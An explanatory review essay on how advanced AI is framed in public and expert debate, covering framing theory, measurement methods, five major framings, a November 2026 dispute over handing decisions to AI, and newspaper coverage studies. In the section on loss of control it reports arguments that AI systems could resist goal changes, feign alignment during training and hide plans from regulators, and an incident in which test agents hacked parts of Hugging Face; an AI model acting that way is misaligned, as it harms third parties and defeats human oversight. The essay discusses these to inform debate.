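# Which framings of advanced AI dominate public and expert discussion, and what they crowd out

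## What is a framing, and how can anyone tell that one dominates?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means, roughly, computer systems that can do a wide range of the intellectual work people do, such as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Journalists, researchers, companies and governments describe these systems differently. Some treat AI as a business tool, others as a contest between nations. Some write about the harm it already does or the possibility that it will cause human extinction, and some expect it to spread much as earlier technologies did. Scholars of communication call each of these descriptions a framing, and have argued for decades about what a framing is and how to find one in a text.

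The idea of framing goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1974 book *Frame Analysis*, which is about "the organization of experience" (quoted in Persson, 2023, *Frame Analysis*). Goffman's starting point was that people cannot take in the whole of a situation, so they rely on "primary frameworks", ready-made schemes for sorting what they see and giving it meaning (summarised in Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007, *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*). Someone who sees two people shouting in the street may take it for a quarrel or a rehearsal, and will notice different things in each case. People usually do not choose these frames deliberately.

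Media researchers mostly use a later definition, which applies to texts. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as picking out certain parts of a situation and making them "more salient" (more noticeable or memorable), which promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters who used the cold war frame picked out civil wars abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four. What it omits can matter as much as what it includes, because readers rarely think of an explanation they have not encountered.

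Take the release of ChatGPT to the public, free of charge, in November 2022. A reporter could tell that event in at least three ways:

| | Contest between nations | Present harms | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The country may lose its lead, or never catch up | People rely on a chatbot that produces false and biased text | The abilities of AI systems may outgrow anyone's means of controlling them |
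| Culprit | Rival governments that invest heavily, and slow officials at home | A company that released a product with known faults | Competition that pushes every laboratory to hurry |
| Remedy | Public money for chips and research | Audits, and liability for damage | Limits on stronger systems, and research on control |

The columns don't contradict one another, so a person could believe everything in the nine cells. A framing also doesn't determine which policies its users support. Ferree, Gamson and colleagues (2009), in *Framing*, warn against confusing frames with policy positions. For example, two officials who both see AI as a contest between nations may still disagree about whether to restrict chip exports.

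The best-known evidence that framing changes decisions is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. Subjects imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 percent of this group took the certain option.

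That experiment holds the facts constant and changes the wording, which researchers call equivalence framing. The columns of the table contain different facts, so they are examples of emphasis framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object that scholars now use "framing" so loosely that it overlaps with persuasion and several other effects, and explains very little. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, answer that limiting the term to strictly equivalent wordings leaves out most of what journalists do when they frame a subject. Only the broad definition is much use for AI, but it covers changes in content as well as wording, so the swing of 50 percentage points in the disease experiment can't be used to estimate how far a newspaper moves its readers by writing about extinction instead of discrimination.

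### Agenda-setting

Coverage can also affect which subjects people consider important, an effect called agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, and sorted both the answers and the news those voters received into 15 categories. The correlation between emphasis in the news and the voters' own priorities was .967 for major news items and .979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

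McCombs and Shaw pointed out that these correlations do not prove that the media caused the public's priorities. Editors may follow their readers, or both may follow events and candidates. The same caution applies to most claims about the effects of AI coverage.

Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. They attribute the two effects to different processes. Agenda-setting works through repeated coverage, which makes an issue easier to recall. Framing works by linking two ideas, such as tax policy and unemployment, so that the audience accepts that one bears on the other. A month of front-page stories about AI might therefore move it up the public's list of national problems without changing whether people see it as a matter for labour law or for the army.

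Maxwell McCombs later disputed the division between framing and agenda-setting. He described framing as "second-level" agenda-setting, in which the media make certain aspects of an issue more salient. The dispute matters for AI because extinction can count either as one way of describing AI or as a separate subject that competes with discrimination and job loss for attention. People who complain that extinction is a distraction usually mean that it takes attention from other subjects, so their claim is largely about agenda-setting.

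### Four measures of dominance

To call a framing dominant is to say that it leads on some measure, and the choice of measure matters a good deal.

The simplest measure of dominance is the number of articles, posts or papers that use the framing. Even counting them requires judging prominence. McCombs and Shaw separated major from minor items, so a front-page lead did not count the same as a short report inside the paper. Entman criticised researchers who add up positive and negative statements as though readers noticed all of them equally.

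Ferree, Gamson and colleagues (2009), in *Standing*, define standing as having a voice in the media, which means that journalists quote a speaker's interpretation, directly or indirectly. Workers who lose their jobs to software may appear in dozens of news stories and still lack standing, because no journalist quotes their explanation of what happened.

Shared assumptions are harder to count, because people seldom state what nobody disputes. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or to try sanctions first, with war likely later. Hardly anyone in the political elite proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A researcher who counted articles for and against immediate war could have found a lively, balanced debate and missed what both sides agreed on. A researcher can look for such assumptions by asking what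 both sides of a dispute accept. For instance, legislators who disagree about AI regulation may all assume that their country has to stay ahead of its rivals.

Adoption in policy means that a framing shapes laws, budgets or the duties of agencies. *The forest environmental frontier in Russia*, a forestry study that draws on the political scientist Maarten Hajer, separates conceptualisation from institutionalisation. The distinction is useful outside forestry too, because a way of talking can spread through a whole society before any official acts on it.

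These measures can give very different results. Suppose a small country's newspapers print 100 articles about AI in a month, and its parliament passes one law on the subject.

| Framing | Articles that lead with it | Quoted speakers who advance it | Articles that take its main premise for granted | Laws that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tool | 55 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Contest between nations | 10 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
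| Present harms | 20 | 25 | 30 | 1 |
| Extinction risk | 15 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

The business articles are mostly short rewrites of company announcements and quote about one speaker for every two articles. The extinction articles are long features that quote more than three speakers each. Almost every journalist assumes that the country must keep up with its neighbours, though few write about it. The law deals with discrimination in hiring software. Four commentators could each name a different dominant framing for that month and cite a number to support it.

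None of the four columns records what readers believe, but Entman defines a dominant meaning by its audience, as the interpretation that the most people are likely to notice, process and accept. A framing can appear throughout newspaper coverage without having that effect, and only surveys or experiments can show whether it does.

### Low attention, crowding out and marginalisation

People who complain about the AI debate often treat three claims as one: that a subject gets little attention, that another subject caused the shortfall, and that the shortfall is unfair. A subject could get little attention without another subject being the cause, and even if another subject is the cause, the shortfall could be fair.

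Showing that a subject gets little attention requires a count of the coverage and something to compare it with. Twenty articles a month on biased hiring software may be few compared with the number on new chatbots, even if it is many more than biased lending software gets. Claiming that the subject gets too little attention also requires an argument about how much it deserves, which a count can't provide.

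Crowding out is a causal claim about what would have happened otherwise, so shares of coverage are poor evidence for it. Suppose that articles on present harms rise from 20 to 40 a month while articles on extinction rise from 5 to 60. Present harms fall from 80 to 40 percent of the combined total, although their coverage has doubled. The doubling doesn't refute the claim either, because coverage of present harms might have reached 60 articles without the talk of extinction. A sudden burst of attention to one subject, such as the response to a widely reported open letter, would provide better evidence if coverage of the other then fell below its earlier trend and no other event could explain the drop.

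It also matters where the crowding out is supposed to occur, because evidence of it in one place is not evidence of it in another. Newspapers have limited space, and legislators have limited time. Readers might be affected differently. *Reconceptualizing cognitive media effects theory and research under the judged usability model* proposes that coverage may actively suppress a consideration, so that people find it less usable when they make a judgment.

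A view or group is systematically marginalised when it persistently gets less uptake for reasons other than the quality or relevance of what is said. To show this, a researcher has to compare contributions of similar merit from different sources over a period long enough to rule out chance. Entman describes how such exclusion could sustain itself. Before the Gulf War, journalists did not consider views outside the accepted options newsworthy, so those views gained few adherents and politicians felt no pressure to consider them.

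The hard part is deciding what counts as relevant. According to Ferree and colleagues, most journalists would say that they quote people with enough political power to affect the outcome, and that their own sympathies play no part. A critic can object that power doesn't make someone right, and a journalist can reply that readers want to know what is going to happen. Statistics on who gets quoted can show how large the gap is, but they can't settle that disagreement.

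### How researchers count framings

Most figures on framings come from content analysis, the systematic labelling of texts. Kunjar and colleagues describe the procedure in detail, using American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. They gathered 3,314 articles that contained the word "mpox" or "monkeypox". Two of the researchers checked a random sample for relevance and found that only 64.2 percent of the articles were about the epidemic. They read 100 relevant articles closely and wrote a codebook with definitions and rules for seven frames. Finally, they independently labelled 100 articles, discussed their disagreements and labelled the articles again.

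To measure how well two coders agree, researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction is large when a frame is rare. One of the seven mpox frames occurred in 9 percent of articles. Two coders who each assigned it at random to 9 percent of them would still agree about 84 percent of the time (0.09² + 0.91²), nearly always because both had marked it absent. In the first round, the two researchers, who had written the codebook themselves, agreed on 86 percent of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.57, slightly below the 0.6 that a common convention sets as the threshold for reasonable reliability. After discussion, kappa rose to 0.84.

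Hand-coding is slow, so researchers with thousands of articles turn to software. A topic model finds words or documents that tend to go together, and the researcher then names the groups. In the mpox study, the topics matched only four of the seven frames, and only as broad subjects with no cause or remedy attached. The same topic can also appear in different frames. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) describe a topic their model found on graphics processors, the chips that run AI systems. An entrepreneur may connect those chips with a new industrial revolution, and a critic may connect them with the fear of uncontrolled AI. Anthis and colleagues therefore treated topics as building blocks and used 57 interviews with AI professionals to learn how people put them together. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse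 of Emerging Technologies*, notes that some studies instead present a list of topics as if it were a list of frames.

Language models can also apply a codebook directly. The best one that Kunjar and colleagues tried, Claude Sonnet 4.0, reached a kappa of 0.63, a little above the human coders' first round and well below their second. It dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The team also had one model label articles with a human codebook and then with a similar-looking codebook that a model had written, and the labels diverged. Small differences in how a category is worded were enough to change the result, which should worry researchers whatever model they use.

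Keywords can change a framing's measured share even more. Graves-Sandriman searched British newspapers for articles with "generative AI" or a close variant in the headline or opening, and found 240, all from 2023. This search excluded stories about ChatGPT that used none of those phrases at the top. Anthis and colleagues accepted any article with a term from a long list that included "bot", "big data" and "autonomous vehicle". They collected 371,312 news articles from 2018 to mid-2024, on topics from smart speakers to missiles. Thirty articles about extinction would be an eighth of a sample of 240 but one percent of a sample of 3,000.

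Such differences may explain why some findings contradict each other. Graves-Sandriman cites one study in which American AI news became more negative between 2009 and 2018, and a larger one in which British and American coverage became more positive between 1980 and 2020. The studies differ in countries, period and method, so both findings could be accurate for their own samples.

The categories researchers choose can determine which framing ranks first. Suppose a codebook has one category for extinction and six for present harms, and coders find 20 articles on extinction and 8 on each of the harms. Extinction ranks first, even though the harms together have 48 articles.

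## What are the main framings of advanced AI, and who holds them?

Which framing ranks first can depend on a researcher's categories, so it helps to know what each camp argues. Five framings account for most of the serious debate about advanced AI. Their advocates differ over what kind of thing an AI system is, and most of their disagreements about dangers and remedies follow from that. Some people belong to more than one camp. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has signed a warning about human extinction from AI and also promotes the technology as a source of abundance.

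### Loss of control and extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence would be a system far better than people at practically every kind of thinking. Bostrom argued that such a system could have almost any goal, including one that people find worthless. Bostrom added that almost any goal would give the system reasons to gather resources, keep itself running and stop anyone from changing the goal, since each of these would help it succeed. Such a system could kill everyone without hostility, because people were using resources it needed.

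Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the case more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main addition is that engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know what the system is aiming at. It might behave as its makers wish during training and pursue something else once it has more power, and people might not survive that failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to halt advanced AI development everywhere and monitor the chips it requires.

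Two public statements brought the framing to a wider audience. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, as with the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, signed both. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed only the 2023 statement, which a company could endorse without changing its plans.

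*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of the argument, in which people lose control gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because all three depend on human work. If AI systems do that work instead, governments and firms have less need to respond to what people want. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes decisive risks, which arrive as a single catastrophe, from accumulative ones, which build up from smaller disruptions.

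Critics have often doubted that AI systems have goals in the sense the extinction argument requires. In 2023 a researcher at a leading laboratory told Anthis and colleagues that these systems were a "cacophony" of millions of personalities that probably had no overarching goal. Proponents reply that companies now train systems to pursue tasks for long periods with little supervision. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The incident is good evidence that agents can do serious damage nobody asked for, but weaker evidence for the extinction argument, which requires a system that keeps pursuing a goal despite determined efforts to stop it.

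Some people in this camp now think the dangerous systems are close. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, suggested in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers, or even systems able to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year, but added, "We also might not" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*). Rapid progress has supported the camp's claims about what AI will be able to do, but its claims about what such systems would aim for are still much harder to check.

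### Present harms and corporate power

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined this framing's best-known phrase in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may trust text that nobody meant. Much of the paper is about the problems with larger models, which used more energy and learned from so much internet text that nobody could document it. That text also overrepresents the people who already dominate online discussion. Bender and Gebru wanted developers to select and document their data, and to weigh the drawbacks before building a bigger model.

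In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that regulators should focus instead on the exploitative practices of AI companies, which were concentrating power and deepening inequality. People who hold this framing blame companies and officials for harm, not the machine, so they propose remedies that work on organisations, such as transparency rules and liability for what a product does.

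*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* recounts a 2023 interview in which Hinton said his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". Many writers also separate the two kinds of risk by how many people they affect and how severely. Gradual disempowerment fits that division badly, because it would consist largely of much more extreme versions of things that critics of corporate power already complain about.

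Recent writing in this camp is mostly about power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Émile Torres contrasts what Altman and Amodei say about democracy with what they are building. Amodei also describes AI as a race between a democratic United States and an authoritarian China, and Torres treats this claim as part of the same sales talk.

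The sharpest attack on this camp has come from Bregman, a sympathiser. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he accuses liberals, journalists and academics of denying the threat from AI as the political right denied climate change: "The deniers are us." One of his examples is a 2023 essay in which the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed AI systems as a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching".

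Bregman's charge has force against anyone who still thinks that language models can only mimic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had made a breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem. A system that only repeated its training text could not have done that. Bender could answer that a system can produce correct mathematics without understanding it. More importantly, the argument about corporate power doesn't depend on AI being weak. A company has more power over other people if its model can do original mathematics, so the critics have more to worry about if Bregman is right.

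### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named this framing in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They wrote that to view AI as normal "is not to understate its impact", since electricity and the internet are also normal in their sense. They object to both utopians and pessimists who treat AI as "akin to a separate species". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

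Their central argument is that AI spreads slowly enough to give society time to adjust. A review in Jotwell, an online journal for legal scholars, illustrates this with a legal research tool. Creating a better language model is invention, using the model to power the tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion takes much longer because firms have to change how they work. On this account, most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, with some innovation.

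Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do. They therefore expect familiar methods, such as restricted access and monitoring, to do much to keep AI under control. *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, takes its title from this distinction.

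Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is resilience, which means spreading defences through society so that no single failure is catastrophic. The alternative is nonproliferation, where governments try to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. In May 2026 they argued in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that nonproliferation worked tolerably for nuclear weapons because the enriched uranium they require is hard to get. They said that AI has no such bottleneck and that rival states can match the leading systems within months. Restrictions on what companies release would also affect people who had done no harm.

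Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who examined whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agreed with them about jobs, since unemployment was low and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. He disagreed about danger, because AI systems develop abilities that their makers don't foresee, and he thought this could justify extraordinary government action.

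Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their two conclusions rest on different arguments. Slow diffusion explains why jobs don't disappear suddenly, but it doesn't protect against criminals, who don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. How much harm attackers do depends on whether they gain more from a new ability than defenders do. This clarification is important because readers can easily take "normal" to mean that AI will spread slowly and therefore be safe.

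Events since then have partly supported both sides. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes the adoption of generative AI as still ordinary, even boring. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that included reporters from The Harvard Crimson that someone who had learned of today's capabilities five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes many critical weaknesses that AI systems found in the internet's core infrastructure in October 2026, and an urgent effort to repair them before criminals could use them. That effort was a form of resilience, though governments and companies had to build it in a hurry.

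AI companies may be the hardest case for the diffusion argument. By September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing over 90 percent of the company's code and speeding up work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). An AI company doesn't need to wait for law firms to adopt its invention before using it itself, and if invention speeds up enough, slow adoption elsewhere leaves less time than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their view of the underlying evidence has shifted a little. In May 2026 they and three colleagues criticised Google for claiming that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt that turned out to run to many thousands of lines, but they also accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

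The label has opponents on both sides. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Audrey Watters, an education writer on the critical side, rejects the word "normal" as rhetoric (Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*). Neither objection bears on whether diffusion is slow.

### A cultural and social technology

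Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, whose fields include political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, proposed another framing in "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", published in *Science* in March 2025. They argue that large models are closer to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned, and that it is a mistake to treat them mainly as intelligent agents. In their view, a language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into something a user can query, much as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number.

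This is more specific than calling AI normal, because a chatbot, like print but unlike electricity, can change which ideas people pass on. The four scholars therefore ask whether models will make culture more uniform, and who will gain or lose when a machine summarises other people's work. They note that societies developed new norms and institutions to cope with earlier technologies of this kind. They want social scientists and engineers to work together on the equivalents for AI.

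A critic can object that AI systems, unlike libraries, have broken into other companies' computers. Farrell and Shalizi had already offered an answer in a 2023 article for *The Economist*, which described markets and bureaucracies as monsters that people already live with. Both lack minds, yet they produce results that nobody intended and individuals can't control. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who treats surprising behaviour as proof of a mind, but it fits AI agents less well because they can make plans and hide them from regulators, and markets can't.

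Gopnik has long argued that language models are good at imitation and poor at the kind of discovery that children make by experimenting with the world. The original mathematics that models produced in 2026 counts against the strong version of that claim, in which models only pass on what people already know. The results are compatible with a narrower version, in which models are poor at discoveries that require experimenting with physical objects, because a proof doesn't require such experiments.

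### Acceleration and abundance

Advocates of acceleration regard delay as the main danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and many other causes. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement with similar views, want companies to build quickly and governments not to interfere. In *The death of humanity*, published in *Fortune* in October, Messer (2026) wrote that "the most magical age in human history" is arriving, rather than humanity's end. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a more cautious case for abundance, suggesting that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

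The obvious objection is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Suppose, as a rough and generous estimate, that advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. Each year of delay would then lead to 30 million deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A year's delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would make that threshold much lower. However, a delay that merely let a less careful developer take the lead would not reduce the risk.

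Andreessen replies that the risk is close to zero because software is not alive and doesn't want anything. This puts the accelerationists in the same position as the critics of Bostrom's argument, and the behaviour of recent AI agents is just as hard for them to reconcile with their view. They also have to explain who would receive the abundance, and critics of corporate power usually challenge them on this point.

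Several of the best-known builders have become more cautious. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed calls for greater caution in 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. By December, Amodei had published a second essay on the need to "pace the frontier", with five proposals for legislation, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). People still promise abundance from AI, but fewer of them argue that nobody should slow down.

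### Other ways of dividing the debate

Researchers who study these arguments have divided them differently. In October 2024, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues described four narratives about generative AI. The Hertie School, one co-author's university, summarised them in *Anita Gohdes* (2024). Three of the four have a close counterpart among the five framings.

| Framing | Nearest narrative in Gilardi and colleagues | What an AI system is | Preferred response |
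|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Existential risk | An agent that may have its own goals | Slow or halt the strongest systems |
| Present harms | Real, immediate societal risks | A product that a company is responsible for | Hold companies to account |
| Normal technology | None | A tool that spreads slowly | Build resilience |
| Cultural technology | None | A means of sharing what people know | Develop new norms and institutions |
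| Acceleration | Effective accelerationist | A tool that can solve most problems | Build faster |

The remaining narrative, "balanced risks", holds that governance should cover both existential and immediate risks. It is closer to a policy position than to a separate idea of what AI is. The two cells are empty partly because the essays on normal and cultural technology both appeared in 2025. The four narratives are also almost entirely about risk, so a coder using them would have trouble placing a calm article about how hospitals are adopting AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) has the same gap, since it sorts narratives about AI risk into those of existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical scholars.

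Gilardi and colleagues also found that 46 percent of news articles on generative AI were negative. An article about deepfakes and one about extinction would both count as negative, so the figure can't be used to tell which narrative was more common.

Anthis and colleagues, whose team includes James Evans, looked for debates instead of camps. Besides the newspaper articles, they collected 1,391,195 posts from verified Twitter accounts, dating from January 2018 to April 2023. Their 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, were with 44 people, because 13 took part both times. Anthis found them through the attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn, so they were probably more engaged with the field than most of their colleagues. The team identified three debates:

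- Method: whether people build AI from the top down, by writing rules, or from the bottom up, by letting a system learn from data. Enthusiasts associate learning from data with rapid progress, while critics associate it with bias and unpredictable behaviour.
- Mind: whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. One interviewee called the coworker idea "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim. Another would grant a chatbot the status of "an early proto-entity".
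- Morality: whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

On the moral question, interviewees tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. If other professionals are similar, the balanced narrative may be more common in policy papers than in conversation. Anthis and colleagues also warn that a message can lose its second half as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may reach investors as "superintelligence is coming", and encourage them to hurry. They cite Altman's remark that Yudkowsky, who wants to stop work on superintelligence, was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

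The study has limits. One person coded the interviews, all the material was in English, and the team makes no strong causal claims. The interviews also took place when most people knew AI as a chatbot. Whether AI is a tool or a coworker is a different question now that agents work for long periods without supervision.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of rival AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Much of the argument was about how to describe the idea.

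In August, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched an OpenAI blog about how a free society could "preserve individual rights and agency". In an October lecture at Harvard, Ball attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. A month later, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), by the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted an unnamed builder of AI at a large laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other. *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (Parekh, 2026) recounts how the venture capitalist Bill Gurley then helped to spread the label "handoverism" for the idea, days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

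On 25 November Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees believed that humanity would do so, and in many cases should. The headline described a clash over "surrendering human free will", which is very different from giving up some decisions. A patient who lets a machine choose the dose of a drug gives up a decision but keeps their free will. The report also combines a prediction that humanity will hand over power with the view that it should, which makes what may be a resigned forecast, like the one Teslo heard, seem closer to a programme.

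Amodei rejected the strongest wording the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern people, which he opposes, and letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. He accused rival executives of repeating "slogans like 'human control and agency'" without doing anything different in their products (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report.

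The executives' stated positions were hard to tell apart. Earlier that month, as Castro noted, Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about handing over government. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, also opposed a "handover", and Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Each side had commercial reasons for its wording. Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the report, and some executives elsewhere feared that talk of handing over decisions was adding to a public backlash against the whole industry.

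Amodei's distinction doesn't fully resolve the underlying disagreement. It works well for self-driving cars, but less well for a passage in his 2024 essay that imagines, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. In February 2026 he had also said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, although he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. The Straits Times pointed out that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

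The wording kept changing after the first exchange. By 1 December, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026), published in *Time*, was describing the issue as one of sovereignty, a word more often applied to nations. "Handover", "free will" and "sovereignty" all suggest that AI capable of running society is coming and that people will soon have to decide how much to let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that premise. Critics of corporate power might ask who makes these decisions now, since most of the people arguing about human control of AI were also selling it.

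## Which framings lead in the news, and who supplies them?

Company executives did most of the talking in the November dispute, and they also supply much of the everyday AI news. Most researchers who have counted news articles find that the articles present AI chiefly as a useful product or a source of economic growth, and that extinction gets a small share of the coverage. Because these researchers used different newspapers, years and codebooks, small differences between their figures mean little.

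### The press before ChatGPT

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) sampled 399 articles that mentioned AI, published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, ahead of science and technology with 96 and politics with 49. About 53 percent of the articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI, and 48 percent at least one risk. Articles mainly about business were more one-sided, with 51 mentioning only benefits and 15 only risks.

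Ethics came up more often toward the end of the sample, rising from 8 percent of articles in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018. Few journalists discussed it in much depth. Most only raised a general worry about privacy or misuse in the headline, the opening or the last paragraph. The New York Times published well over half of the articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample, so its coverage strongly influences all these figures.

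According to research reviewed in *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), English-language outlets wrote more about the expected benefits of AI than about its risks until ChatGPT appeared, although they had been growing more critical and treating AI more as a political subject. Vicsek and colleagues also counted articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The number peaked in 2019, fell for a few years and then shot up in 2023.

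Their detailed analysis covers part of that trough, from July 2021 to June 2022. Three coders labelled 208 articles in which AI was a central topic. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent and costs in 37 percent, but the newspapers differed a lot:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
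| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |

The overall lead for benefits comes entirely from the Journal, a business newspaper that published nearly half of the articles. Without it, costs would have led by 46 percent to 34.

The drawbacks described in the articles were mostly mundane. Just over half of the articles said AI didn't work well enough, and about a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to human existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (a system as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) hardly appeared, and journalists who used them tended to criticise them. Vicsek and colleagues set out to measure hype but found more disappointment. For example, one article treated IBM's Watson system as a lesson in overpromising.

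*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers an overlapping period in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, using one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each country. The study found 1,588 articles that contained some interpretation of AI, published from November 2020 until mid-November 2022, about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Eleven coders sorted the interpretations into six frames.

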